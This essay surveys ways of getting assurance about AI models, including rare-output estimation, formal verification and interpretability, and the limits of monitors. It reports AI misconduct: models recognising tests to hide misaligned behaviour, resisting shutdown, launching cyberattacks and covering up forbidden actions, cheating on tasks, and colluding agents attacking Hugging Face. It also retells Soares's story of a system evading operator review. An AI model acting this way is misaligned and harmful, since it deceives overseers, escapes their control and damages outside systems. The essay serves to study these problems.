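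ARC's answer is to search for structure so thoroughly that the conclusion becomes robust. It hopes to build the explanation alongside the model, adding structure as training creates it and using about as much compute as the training itself. An algorithm would then use the explanation to calculate the estimate. ARC doesn't expect anyone to read the explanation, which might be as large as the network and just as incomprehensible. Even if all this worked, a developer might learn how often a model fails without understanding why, and so would still be unable to make the fourth and strongest claim.

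Since 2025 ARC has judged its methods against random sampling. It conjectures that every type of network has an estimation method that, given an explanation about as long as the network's list of weights, is on average at least as accurate as sampling with the same amount of computation. Suppose the known structure of a network suggests that its average output is 0, but it outputs 1 on each of a hundred inputs. Sampling would give an estimate of 1, while ARC's kind of method would count those hundred inputs as 1 and all the others as 0 until someone finds the reason for the pattern.

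### Outputs too rare to sample

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) compared ways of estimating rare events in language models with one, two and four layers. The researchers defined eight random sources of text, such as strings of English words or pieces of Python code, and chose 256 word-pieces for each source and model. Each method had to estimate how often the model would pick a given word-piece next. The researchers ran about 4.3 billion samples to establish the true probabilities, which lay between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Each method could run the model only about 65,000 times, so plain sampling would usually have found no cases.

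Two of the methods search for inputs that produce the rare output and then correct for the search. If the search makes an input 1,000 times as common as it is in the original source, each hit on that input counts as 1/1,000 of a hit.

The other methods work from activations. The better one records about 65,000 activations and splits each into two uncorrelated parts. It then treats the parts as independent and combines every first part with every second part, which gives about 4.3 billion artificial activations. The estimate is the proportion of these that would lead to the rare output.

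Both input searches beat both activation methods, and the better activation method beat plain sampling. Wu and Hilton still consider activation methods worth pursuing, because an input search is useless when nobody can find the inputs. If a model computed a cryptographic hash (a scrambled code for its input), finding an input that gives a particular code would be infeasible, but anyone could still estimate how often that code occurs by treating the codes as random. Activation estimates could also offer a new way to make failures rarer, since a developer could train the model to lower the estimate. Training a model to lower an input search's estimate amounts to ordinary adversarial training, in which developers find bad inputs and train on them.

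The ranking of the methods depended on how they were scored. For the rarest outputs, the input searches often found nothing and gave an estimate of zero, for which Wu and Hilton's score is undefined. To avoid this, they fitted a correction to each method's estimates, but the correction uses the true probabilities, which nobody would have in practice. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) used a score that accepts estimates of zero and lets the user choose how much more to penalize underestimates than overestimates.

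Parulekar and Liu also tried a new activation method that approaches the rare event in stages. If one activation in ten reaches the first level, one in ten of those reaches the second, and so on, nine levels give an estimate of one in a billion. When overestimates and underestimates were penalized about equally, the new method beat all the others on the one-layer and four-layer models and tied with Wu and Hilton's activation method on the two-layer model. Wu and Hilton's method tends to overestimate, so it did better than the new one when underestimates were penalized much more heavily.

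Overestimating is the safer error when checking a dangerous system, but a tendency to overestimate doesn't guarantee an upper bound. Parulekar and Liu's method badly underestimated some outputs, which they traced to a mismatch between the real activations and the distribution they had assumed. Both studies also look only at single word-pieces, and a developer worried about one of those could filter it out. Wu and Hilton acknowledge that the behaviours people really worry about probably involve long outputs or interaction with the outside world.

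### Random networks and tiny trained ones

In May 2026, calculation clearly beat sampling on one class of networks. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* describes an algorithm for MLPs, which are plain stacks of neuron layers. The algorithm passes statistics such as means and correlations through the network layer by layer, without running the network on any input. On networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, it was more accurate than sampling at computing budgets spanning seven orders of magnitude, and it sometimes needed less than a hundredth of the operations.

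The advantage was even greater for rare outputs. Using about as much computation as N sampling runs, ARC's algorithm sometimes estimated probabilities 100 times smaller than 1/N to within 30%. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) suggests that further work could make training much more efficient when rare events account for most of the loss.

However, these networks had random weights. Training can create specific, complicated relationships between neurons, and the algorithm would need a way to identify which ones to track. ARC compares its result to the first step of a proof by induction and expects the next step, from random to trained networks, to be much harder. Elsewhere, ARC says it eventually plans to estimate how often a model would cause a catastrophe and train the model until that estimate is acceptably low. This would put the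 estimate under the same pressure as the reading in Hubinger's gold-coin example, so the plan depends on an estimator that stays accurate when models are trained against it.

Even tiny trained networks are hard to analyze. In January 2026, ARC released *AlgZoo*, a collection of trained models with between 8 and 1,408 parameters (weights, in these models). One family is trained to find the position of the second-largest number in a list. The smallest of these that ARC discusses has ten parameters and takes two numbers as input, so the correct output is the position of the smaller one.

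This model compares its two possible answers by computing a₀x₀ − a₁x₁, where x₀ and x₁ are the inputs. a₀ and a₁ are always positive but change from one region of the input plane to another. The result should be positive when x₀ is larger and negative when x₁ is larger. ARC checked the regions one at a time. In most of them the sign is always right. In the two regions that contain pairs of nearly equal numbers, a₀ and a₁ match only to within about one part in 2,048, so the model can get very close pairs wrong. ARC calculated that the model gets about 1 in 2π × 2,048 ≈ 13,000 inputs wrong, which is very close to the error rate in tests.

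For this model, ARC can in effect make the strongest of the four claims, because it knows where all the failures are and why they occur. But the number of regions grows exponentially with a network's depth, so the same approach soon becomes infeasible. ARC believes it more or less understands a model with 32 parameters, for which it used approximate symmetries to reduce the number of checks.

The next model that ARC studied closely has 432 parameters and is 95.3% accurate at finding the second-largest of ten numbers, a task that any modern language model can do. ARC worked out roughly what five of its sixteen neurons do. One tracks the largest number that came before the latest one. Most of the other eleven have too many strong connections to be analyzed separately like this, and the approximation errors grow as the analysis reaches more complicated neurons. ARC had no method for estimating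 the model's accuracy from its weights as efficiently as sampling does, and said that finding one would be a major breakthrough.

### Guaranteed safe AI

Even a perfect proof about a model's outputs doesn't show how those outputs affect the world. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes combining the AI with three other components to cover both. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings, and a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a certificate, which others can check, that the system meets the specification according to the world model. For the medical chatbot, the world model might predict the level of a drug in a patient's blood from the dose and the patient's weight. The specification would set a maximum level, and the verifier would show that no answer the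 chatbot can give leads to a higher level.

The certificate can be an absolute proof, an upper limit on the probability of harm, or an estimate of that limit that becomes exact as computation increases. The world model should be conservative where it is uncertain.

Dalrymple and colleagues argue that testing can't replace such a certificate. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users got around its safeguards within a day of release. Dalrymple and colleagues also compare AI with bridge building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, but the failure rate fell below 0.4% per decade once engineers had a deeper theory. The comparison supports developing better theory, but it is weaker support for formal certificates, because 0.4% is a measured failure rate and nobody proved that the bridges would stand.

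The most common objection concerns the world model and the specification. Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) points out that proofs apply to systems of symbols, not to the physical world. Engineers used formal verification on the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. This guaranteed that the program would not fail because of its own bugs, but not that the rover would land. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and according to one analysis Dickson cites, software accounts for only about 20% of the risk.

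The gap is far wider in biology. Dickson notes that in 2022 one of the most advanced cell simulations covered 20 simulated minutes of a minimal cell, which is simpler than a human cell, and that a human body has an estimated 36 trillion cells. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds similarly estimates that such proposals would require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Dickson adds that people would also have to check that the physical machine in front of them is the one the proof describes, which a user of an online chatbot cannot do.

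A reader who replied to Dickson thought the essay attacked a stronger claim than supporters of the approach had made. The supporters had given narrower examples, such as a DNA synthesiser that provably cannot make certain pathogens, or a computer that nobody can log in to without the right credentials. Checking a DNA sequence against a list doesn't require simulating a human body. The reply is fair, and it shows that the approach is most promising for limiting what a machine around the AI can do, although a list covers only the dangers that someone has put on it.

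Specifications for a language model's own behaviour are harder to narrow down. Dickson gives the example of misinformation, where even a genuine photograph can mislead people if presented out of context. Wu and Hilton suggest that vague requirements could be made formal by asking another AI model. For example, "the model writes buggy code" could mean that GPT-4 answers yes when asked whether the code contains bugs. A proof or estimate would then be about GPT-4's verdicts, including its mistakes. ARC's plan relies on a similar judge to recognise catastrophes, and ARC acknowledges that a cleverer model could fool the judge.

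### What AI-written proofs change

By late 2026, AI systems had proved major open conjectures in mathematics, often in languages that let a computer check every step. Dickson had accepted in 2024 that AI would probably help with proving. Gross and colleagues had to invent their own proof strategies, including the averaging trick, but AI systems could presumably now do much of that work for many more networks. They might also notice structure that people could miss, such as one half of ARC's circuit being the opposite of the other. Nobody would have to trust the system that wrote a proof, because a computer can check the finished proof.

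But making proofs easier to produce doesn't help where no short proof exists. If the errors in a network cancel only by coincidence, even the best mathematician may need a very long calculation to show that they cancel, and some verification problems are computationally hard for anyone.

Someone also has to decide what to prove. Mathematicians have agreed on precise statements of famous conjectures, often for decades, but nobody has one for "the chatbot never gives a dangerous dose". AI systems can draft one, but people have to judge whether the draft says what they meant, and a proof checker can't do that. If the draft leaves out patients who give their weight in pounds, those patients could get the wrong dose even after a computer has confirmed every line of the proof.

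## The case that the tools add safety but no guarantee

Some people who build transparency tools no longer expect a guarantee from them but still want developers to use them. One is Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind. Robert Wiblin, introducing an interview with Nanda, calls him a founding figure of mechanistic interpretability, the study of the mechanisms inside a network. Wiblin says Nanda now thinks the most ambitious version of that project is "probably dead" and sees no path to deeply and reliably understanding what AI systems are thinking.

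### Nanda's argument

Nanda set out the reasons in May 2025, in reply to a common argument that Nanda had once accepted. According to that argument, black-box tests are weak because a capable enough deceptive model could tell testers whatever they want to hear, and nothing in its outputs would distinguish it from an honest one. Faking what happens inside the network seems much harder, so developers have to look there if they want to know whether a model is deceiving them.

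Nanda agrees that models can fool black-box tests, and accepts that hiding something in the activations may be harder. But this doesn't show that white-box tools are reliable, because a flaw in one method isn't evidence that another method works.

White-box tools can be wrong even when a model isn't hiding anything. Superposition can hide features, dictionaries miss some of them, and people can misread the ones they do find. Researchers have no known correct explanations to compare theirs against, so they can't easily tell whether their explanations are getting better. Most of the best results come from toy models or from language models that were already out of date. Applying the tools to larger models will probably take a lot of work by other AI models, which also make mistakes.

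Nanda also suspects that networks combine some clean structure with a long tail of messy rules of thumb and special cases. Nanda guesses that important capabilities, including deception, are in the clean part, but can't be sure. If this guess is wrong, the most dangerous mechanisms are in the messy part, where the tools work worst.

The next premise is that it is hard to prove a model has no mechanism for deception. Someone who finds one can show it to other people, but someone who finds nothing has to rule out having missed it. Nanda doesn't know whether that would require understanding 90%, 99% or 99.99% of a model, and researchers disagree about whether even 99.9% would be enough. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that a model is deceptive, and inspects it with a tool that misses half of all deceptive models and never flags an honest one. A clean result lowers the chance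 only to about 5%. If the tool missed one in ten, the chance would fall to about 1%. A developer who doesn't know the miss rate can't work out how much a clean result lowers the chance.

Nanda concludes that neither kind of method is on course to provide highly reliable safeguards against superintelligence, meaning AI systems far more intelligent than people. Nanda suggests that "highly reliable" might roughly mean a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophic outcome, and adds that the argument doesn't depend on the exact number. A worst-case guarantee is a much stricter standard, because a safeguard that stopped each of a thousand independent threats with 99.9% probability would still have a 63% chance of letting at least one through. Anyone who thinks 99.9% is unachievable must therefore think a guarantee is unachievable too.

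The argument is a forecast, though, and Nanda isn't very confident in it. It concerns what human researchers can achieve with roughly the current approaches, and a change in how developers train models could overturn it. Nanda's main reservation is that a data centre full of AI systems, doing the equivalent of thousands of years of interpretability research, might make unexpected breakthroughs or simply inspect every feature in a dictionary in detail. Nanda thinks this could well happen before superintelligence and doesn't feel able to predict the results. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) notes that people already use AI systems to speed up AI research.

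Extra labour would help most with problems of scale. It is less clear how it would make up for the lack of known correct answers, because a billion labels written by AI systems need checking just as much as a hundred written by people.

### What an extra layer buys

Nanda wants developers to combine many imperfect safeguards. Some would be black-box methods, such as having another model read a model's written reasoning, or questioning many copies of a model to look for inconsistencies. Among white-box tools, probes take little enough compute to run all the time, and dictionaries can reveal things nobody was looking for. White-box tools can also suggest explanations for strange behaviour, which people can then test by other means. A wrong explanation does little harm beyond the time spent testing it.

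People often compare a collection like this to slices of Swiss cheese. Every slice has holes, but a fault gets through only where the holes line up. Take two checks with miss rates m₁ and m₂, and let ρ be the correlation between their misses, which is 0 if the checks miss faults independently. The share of faults that gets past both checks is:

m₁m₂ + ρ√(m₁(1 − m₁)m₂(1 − m₂))

If two checks each miss 10% of faults, the formula puts the share that escapes both at 1% plus ρ times 9%, where ρ is the correlation between their misses. If the checks are independent, 1% of faults escape both. At a correlation of 0.5, 5.5% escape both, because a fault that escapes one check has a 55% chance of escaping the other. If the checks miss exactly the same faults, 10% escape both and the second check adds nothing.

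A less accurate tool can therefore add more safety than a more accurate one if its misses are independent of those of the existing tests. Suppose a developer's behavioural tests miss 10% of faults. Adding a second set of tests that also misses 10%, with a correlation of 0.5 between the two sets' misses, lowers the joint miss rate to 5.5%. Adding instead a probe that misses half of all faults, but independently of the tests, lowers it to 5%. This is why Nanda can be pessimistic about the tools and still recommend them.

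These figures assume that an alarm from either check is enough to flag a fault. For monitoring a model in use, Nanda suggests running a cheap probe on everything and a more expensive check only when the probe fires. This saves money and reduces false alarms, but a fault then gets through if either check misses it.

| Correlation between misses | Faults missed if either check can raise the alarm | Faults missed if the second check runs only after the first fires |
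|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 19% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 14.5% |
| 1 | 10% | 10% |

Two independent checks run in sequence miss nearly twice as many faults as either would alone. A developer using this arrangement would want an oversensitive probe that misses very few faults and rely on the more resource-intensive check to dismiss the false alarms.

### Whether internal evidence fails differently

The benefit of a white-box layer depends on ρ, and there are reasons to expect it to be fairly low. Training mostly scores a model's outputs, so it puts more pressure on what the model writes than on the activations behind it. If a model behaves well because it recognises a set of tests, all the tests can fail together, but the activations may still show that recognition. Using their text tool, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found cases where Claude Opus 4.6 believed it was being evaluated but did not write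 this.

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier case from Anthropic. When the company ran its existing alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour had unexpectedly fallen to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests, and chose the most ethical action when it did. A team led by Jack Lindsey used a single pair of contrasting prompts to make a steering vector for "this is a test". A steering vector is a direction in activation space that researchers add or subtract to change a model's behaviour. When the team subtracted this one while the model was running, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%.

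This is good evidence that a white-box method can expose what a whole set of behavioural tests has missed. It's less clear how far to trust the 8%, because the vector might also have carried some concept related to misalignment and so caused the bad behaviour instead of uncovering it. Nanda and colleagues think this is unlikely. They also report that several other vectors stopped the model from mentioning tests without making it behave worse.

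Some faults would escape both kinds of check. If a fault appears only after a rare trigger and no test includes that trigger, the outputs will look normal, and the activations may too. Even a few such faults can greatly increase the share that all the checks miss. Three independent checks that each miss 10% of faults would jointly miss 0.1%, which would meet Nanda's standard. But if 1% of faults are invisible to all three, and the checks are independent on the rest, with each still missing 10% overall, they would jointly miss 1.07%. Adding more checks with the same blind spot could not bring the figure below 1%.

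A developer would struggle to notice the problem because the correlation between any two of these checks is only about 0.09. In a trial with 100 planted faults, two of these checks would both miss about 1.8 faults on average, compared with one if they were independent. The trial might also include no faults of the invisible kind.

### Google DeepMind's change of direction

By December 2025, Nanda's team had given up its goal of completely reverse-engineering neural networks, saying it was disappointed with the progress of such work, both its own and other people's. It now works on what it calls pragmatic interpretability, which means trying to solve particular safety problems and measuring the results. Dictionaries still approximate activations with significant error, and larger dictionaries keep finding concepts that smaller ones missed. Recent models also reason at length, choose words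 partly at random and use outside software, so understanding their behavior requires explaining far more than one pass through a network. Models designed to be easier to understand show no sign of becoming efficient enough for the most capable systems.

Nanda and colleagues also saw new opportunities to study behaviour that had once been hypothetical, because models had begun to recognise tests and exploit flaws in how developers score them.

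The team now begins with a "North Star", a goal that would help make advanced AI safe. It then chooses a proxy task that it can measure on current models and that should track progress towards that goal. If the goal is to find hidden aims in future systems, the proxy task might be to train a known aim into a model and ask researchers who don't know it to find it. The team tries the simplest methods first, including black-box ones, and develops more complicated tools only when those fail.

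The main lesson behind this approach came from sparse autoencoders, which the team studied for much of 2024. The team measured progress by how accurately a dictionary could reproduce activations with few features, and found designs that did better. But nobody could say what a given reduction in error allowed people to do, and the team learned far more from practical tests. It had predicted, for example, that a probe made from a few dictionary features would handle unfamiliar data better than an ordinary probe, which turned out to be mostly false. The dictionaries also did poorly at helping to remove knowledge from a model. They were useful, though, for discovering things nobody had thought to look for, such as features that indicate whether a model knows facts about a particular person or place.

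This is mixed evidence for a guarantee. The dictionaries helped the team discover things it didn't expect, which a search for unknown failures has to do. But the team couldn't determine from its figures for approximation error how much the dictionaries had missed.

### Anthropic's change of priorities

Anthropic's interpretability team made a similar change a year later. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that the team had mainly pursued a long-term programme to understand neural networks fully by breaking them into interpretable components. Such a full understanding has proved difficult, and the team now focuses more on work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It still does some basic research on how models think and how training shapes their behaviour in new situations.

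Lindsey's reasons are more about a growing need for the tools than about disappointment. Claude and other AI systems have launched cyberattacks on real people and systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Investigators need to know what a model was "thinking" when it did these things, or what in its situation led to them. Written reasoning is also becoming a worse guide to a model's thinking. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

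This changes a comparison that Nanda made in 2025, when monitoring written reasoning looked like an easier way than interpretability to make early powerful systems safer. Suppose behavioural checks come to miss 30% of faults instead of 10%, while an independent probe still misses half. Of every 100 faults, the probe used to catch 5 that the behavioural checks missed, and now it catches 15, so it is three times as valuable even though it hasn't improved. But the number that escapes both has risen from 5 to 15 as well, so a greater need for white-box tools can be a sign that oversight is getting worse.

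Anthropic already runs production monitors that build on tools for turning activations into text. In December 2026, Lindsey wrote that these tools were not yet reliable enough to be the primary line of defence. Anthropic therefore uses them as one layer among several, much as Nanda recommended. In April 2025, Amodei had given 2027 as the target date for interpretability to detect most model problems reliably. Other methods have similar problems. AISI warns that the effectiveness and limits of many monitoring techniques are poorly understood, and that some of the most useful ones could get worse as AI develops.

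Neither team's decision shows that a guarantee is impossible, because teams choose their work partly by how soon it might produce results. Nanda and colleagues want results within about ten years and give extra weight to the possibility that AI will match people across most tasks within two to five. Someone who expected to have fifty years could accept everything they report and still work towards full understanding. Nanda's team calls that goal one bet among several, and Gao published a defence of it four days later.

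### The dispute over proxy tasks

*Balancing Rigor and Utility* broadly endorses the new direction set out in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* but warns of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to become less useful once people try to maximise it. The harder researchers work on a proxy task, the more likely it is to drift from the goal it stands for.

Nanda and colleagues had raised the same danger with the example of a lie detector that reacts only when a model explicitly admits to lying. If 90 of the 100 lies in a test set came with such an admission, the detector would catch 90% of them. If only 5 in 100 lies did in real use, it would catch 5%. Nanda and colleagues recommend that researchers regularly look for ways a proxy could mislead them, test their methods on different data, and replace a proxy that no longer tracks its goal.

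*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* makes a harsher criticism. It argues that understanding and intervention have separate measures of success, and that a field pursuing both will end up following the metric and neglecting understanding. Its example is Anthropic's natural language autoencoder, which may invent explanations and gives researchers no way to trace an explanation to the part of the activation that led to it. The essay argues that researchers should commit either to understanding the machine or to improving the metric.

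*A Pragmatic Vision* replies that a proxy task can itself test understanding, because someone who understands something should be able to predict what will happen when it changes. Nanda's team did this with Gemini 2.5 Pro, which sometimes disabled a shutdown script while working through math problems. This could have been a sign of self-preservation. The researchers read the model's written reasoning and concluded that the model was confused, because it couldn't both finish the problems and let itself be shut down. They predicted that it would comply if the prompt said clearly that shutdown took priority, and it always did.

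That was a real test of an explanation, done without white-box tools, but it covered only one model in one setting. In follow-up work, the research group Palisade found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted shutdown even with the clearer instruction. Tests of whether people can find a model's hidden aim also have limits. In one that Nanda and colleagues praise, the researchers could access data that included some obviously suspicious training documents, so some solutions amounted to a sophisticated text search.

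Researchers who aim for full understanding must also use proxies, such as approximation error. Nanda's team spent months reducing that error without learning much about whether dictionaries were useful. Another commenter defended practical tests by quoting the historian of science Thomas Kuhn, who wrote that paradigms gain their status by solving problems that practitioners regard as acute. That is a good reason to prefer methods that perform well on proxy tasks, but not to think that they find every failure.

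Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, made a broader objection in a comment on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. He argued that planning research around its expected impact steers people away from important discoveries, because Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how mechanics or evolution would change the world. Rohin Shah, who Nanda and colleagues say held many of their views before they did, replied that the vast majority of progress comes from the incremental approaches Ngo was criticising.

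Shah thinks that work such as monitoring written reasoning could prevent a catastrophe, though people might not know in advance that they had solved the problem. Ngo, by contrast, wants more research that, if it works, will let people know in advance. A guarantee requires that knowledge, so pragmatic interpretability could prevent a catastrophe, as Shah hopes, without giving a developer a guarantee.

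## The case that assurance must be sought outside the model's internals

Nanda and Lindsey still want developers to look inside their models. Other researchers think most of that effort should go elsewhere, and some argue that certain failures do not correspond to any identifiable part of the model. If so, even a perfect list of features would miss those failures.

### No feature is dangerous by itself

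Charbel-Raphaël made both claims in a 2023 essay. Its main objection to enumerative safety is that harmless models also need features that sound harmful, so a list of features can't show which models are dangerous. An image model with a gun detector, for example, may just be good at recognising guns. The essay compares features to atoms, whose individual danger is a poor guide to the danger of what they make up.

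The properties that worry people are broad abilities, such as hacking or situational awareness (a model's knowledge of its own circumstances). Situational awareness probably draws on many ordinary features, including the date, the location and the user's needs. Removing these would make the product worse. A medical chatbot, for instance, needs the date to work out a patient's age.

Part of the mechanism behind a system's behavior may be outside its network. Charbel-Raphaël borrows the example of a system that follows recipes from a book. Someone who fully understood the network would know that the system follows recipes, but would have to read the book to know what it will cook.

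Researchers may also correctly find no harmful plan in a model because it has not formed one yet. The essay quotes Hubinger's comparison with a factory cleaning robot, which has no need to plan for ending up in a jungle. Likewise, a model that has never had a chance to seize power may have no plan for doing so, but may still do it when the chance comes.

Charbel-Raphaël also thinks that other methods usually do the same job better, and that interpretability mostly explains things people have already discovered by watching behaviour. He predicts that if DeepMind ever announced it had found deception in a language model, ordinary prompting would probably have played a large part in the discovery. Anthropic's experiment with Claude Sonnet 4.5 counts against this view, because the company's tests showed no misaligned behaviour until researchers changed the model's activations.

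Hubinger replied under the essay that the alternatives look even harder. Researchers can study deception without interpretability, but this doesn't tell them how to prevent it, and a model can deceive without writing out its deception legibly. In a later review, Charbel-Raphaël accepts that some of the essay's claims are now incorrect but still defends its priorities. I think the objection about features still holds despite the progress since 2023. A better dictionary would list the gun detector more accurately, but people would still have to work out what the model does with it.

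### Complex systems

AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott, makes a more general argument. It treats AI models as complex systems, in which huge numbers of components interact through many weak connections. Meteorologists don't forecast the weather by tracing every molecule, and few psychologists explain behaviour by adding up the contributions of neurons. People can't fully explain their own decisions either; drivers often don't know why they picked one parking space over the next.

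Hendrycks and Hiscott also argue that an advanced model is too large to be fully captured by an explanation that a person can hold in mind. The model's weights fill terabytes, while such an explanation might fill a kilobyte, about a billion times less. If so short an explanation covered everything the model does, developers could presumably build a far smaller model to do the same job. The short explanation leaves out edge cases, where no simple rule gives the right answer. Risks often arise in these cases, so a guarantee would especially need to cover them.

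This is a strong argument against resting a guarantee on a human-readable summary. It is weaker against explanations that nobody has to read, such as the ones ARC hopes to build. It also doesn't show that individual failures can't be explained. The bracket-counting error that Gao and colleagues predicted, for example, takes only a sentence or two to explain.

The essay also cites methods that looked promising and then disappointed. Saliency maps are meant to highlight the parts of an image that mattered most to a classifier's decision, but in one test they hardly changed when researchers set layers of the classifier to random values. A neuron in the language model BERT seemed to respond to one kind of sentence, but on another dataset it responded most strongly to other kinds. DeepMind researchers spent months finding the components behind one task in a 70-billion-parameter model, and those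 components did worse when the format of the task changed slightly.

Hendrycks and Hiscott conclude that the returns have been "roughly nonexistent". That judgment was harsh in May 2025, and it is harder to defend now that text explanations have led Anthropic to a fault in its training data. But the list shows how often attractive explanations have failed when someone changed the conditions.

Hendrycks and Hiscott instead recommend working from the top down. In representation engineering, researchers look for patterns across many neurons that correspond to a broad characteristic, such as honesty, and then strengthen or weaken those patterns. Hendrycks and Hiscott note that models often keep the same overall behaviour when researchers remove entire layers, which suggests that the organisation of the parts matters more than any single part.

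However, representation engineering is itself a transparency tool, because it uses activations to show what a model represents. Their essay is therefore an argument about the level at which to study a model's internals, and it gives no reason to ignore them. Like probes, the top-down approach is also limited because someone has to choose a characteristic before looking for it.

In *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, the philosophers Lena Kästner and Barnaby Crook agree that dividing an AI system into pieces fails to show how the whole works, but they draw the opposite conclusion. They recommend that researchers borrow the coordinated strategies life scientists use to discover how living things are organised. Organisms are complex too, and biologists have explained a good deal about them through mechanisms, so complexity alone doesn't show that AI systems can't be explained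 this way.

*The limited upside of interpretability* extends the argument beyond the network. An AI agent (a model that acts through software, often over many steps) changes its environment, and those changes affect what it does next. Even with a complete description of the network, there may be no quicker way to predict the outcome than to run the agent in that exact environment.

### Deep deceptiveness

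Nate Soares's *Deep Deceptiveness* (2023) describes how an AI system could deceive its operators even though no part of it is deceptive. In Soares's story, developers have trained a system so thoroughly against deception that it shuts down any line of thought that leads to deception. The system designs experiments and sends instructions for them to a biology lab run by people.

The system has learned to simplify its plans and check the simple versions for flaws. While doing this, it notices that longer lists of instructions bring longer delays at the lab. The delays occur because the operators are reviewing the instructions. They often reject very long lists, but the system has no memory of this, because its developers left interrupted cases out of its training. It has just prepared its longest list yet, and extrapolates a chance of more than 1% that the list will block the lab for 200 years.

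The system therefore looks for a way to avoid the delay, but the trained safeguard stops its reasoning whenever it approaches the subject of the operators' reviews. A general process for restarting stalled work then tries a method that has often helped before, translating the problem into an abstract diagram of points and weighted links, the kind the system uses for strategy games and route planning. The safeguard doesn't react because the diagram represents the operators only as points. A standard search finds a schedule for sending the instructions that makes a long delay unlikely. The system follows this schedule and avoids careful review without ever having considered deceiving anyone.

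Each skill in the story is useful, and developers couldn't remove it without crippling the system. Extending the safeguard to abstract diagrams might make the system worse at strategy games. The skills combine to produce deception because deceiving the operators happens to serve the system's goal, which Soares calls "a fact about the world rather than the AI". As a system gets better at combining its skills to exploit useful facts, it becomes more likely to exploit this one.

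Soares concedes that the story is fanciful. Mark Xu of ARC asked why a blocked system would try something so elaborate when a more mundane workaround might exist, and Soares accepted the question as fair. But the argument doesn't depend on the particular skills, because any set of skills general enough to solve hard problems can combine in many ways.

*Thoughts On (Solving) Deep Deception* gives a real example of deception that involved no reasoning. In 2000 the computer scientist Charles Ofria was studying the evolution of simulated organisms and wanted to limit how fast they replicated. The simulation measured each mutant in an isolated test environment and deleted it if it replicated faster than its parent. The organisms eventually evolved to pause their replication during the test and resume it afterwards. Ofria tried to make the test harder to detect, but he only solved the problem by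 watching for the unwanted behaviour itself and stopping it as it began. The essay concludes that the deception was a property less of the organisms than of their environment and whoever was overseeing them.

I think that goes a little too far. Something in each organism's code had to respond to the test environment. A person who read the code could have found it, but would have needed to know about the test to see why it mattered. Similarly, in Soares's story, the links in the diagram record how carefully each operator tends to check the system's output. A detector for deceptive thoughts would miss this, but someone who understood the whole calculation might notice it.

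Soares sees at least two ways to prevent deception. Developers could build a system whose goals deception would never serve, so that it could freely consider whether to deceive and stay harmless. Or they could make sure that it never combines its skills to deceive, which would require understanding its thinking well enough to notice new combinations as they arise. The argument therefore counts against relying on lists of bad features and detectors for bad thoughts. The second approach would require a deeper understanding of the model than those tools provide.

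### Failures that depend on things outside the network

Other failures depend on facts that nobody can read from the weights, such as what the model is required to do. Someone has to specify that requirement correctly, and it may later change. If a health authority halved the maximum dose of a drug, some of a medical chatbot's answers would become failures even though the model had not changed.

Whether a behaviour is a failure can depend on the context. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an account of a break-in by its own agents, OpenAI says it trains agents to communicate when they share a task. Communication becomes a failure when the agents have separate tasks and OpenAI wants them to work alone. OpenAI adds in its technical report that people often want an intelligent agent to find shortcuts, which makes it hard to decide where to draw the line in training.

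The deployment setting also matters. After the break-in, OpenAI built a test of how often a model attacks computer systems outside its task. When the model ran with the standing instructions and surrounding software of OpenAI's products, the rate could fall by a factor of more than 100. Someone who had only the weights would not know which rate applied.

Models also change after people inspect them. *OpenAI found features in AI models that correspond to different ‘personas’* reports that OpenAI researchers found internal features for different personas, some of them toxic, and said that these features can change drastically during further training. The researchers also found that a few hundred examples of secure code could steer a misaligned model back towards good behaviour. If so little data can repair a model, a similar amount could perhaps damage one, so an inspection covers only the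 version that the inspectors saw. If a model keeps notes between tasks, its memory can change even faster, like the system with the recipe book if somebody added pages every day.

All of this is consistent with the formula for a guarantee, "for every x in X", because the input x can include everything that reaches the network, such as standing instructions, saved notes and messages from other agents. A tool that covered every such x would cover all settings and all memories. But this makes X far larger, and developers have to repeat the work whenever they change the requirement or the weights.

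Even a guarantee for each agent may not hold for a group of them. Suppose each agent is allowed to send up to ten requests a second to a server that can handle 5,000. If 1,000 agents each send ten, the server receives 10,000 requests a second and crashes, although every agent has met its requirement. Nobody could find this fault by examining one agent, because it lies in the number of agents.

### The Hugging Face break-in

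In July 2026, during a cybersecurity evaluation, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The independent evaluator METR investigated with a researcher from Redwood Research. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate on an unsanctioned message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents involved were copies of a single internal research model, and the rest seem to have been copies of GPT-5.6 Sol.

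Many agents had tasks that were impossible to complete as intended. OpenAI found that none of its models had ever solved 198 of the evaluation's 898 tasks, and that 93% of the tasks discussed on the board came from those 198. Most agents had already worked out the answers by cheating, but their written reasoning shows that they expected a scorer to reject answers obtained that way. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. OpenAI's scorer never checked how an agent had found its answer, so the attack could not have improved the agents' scores.

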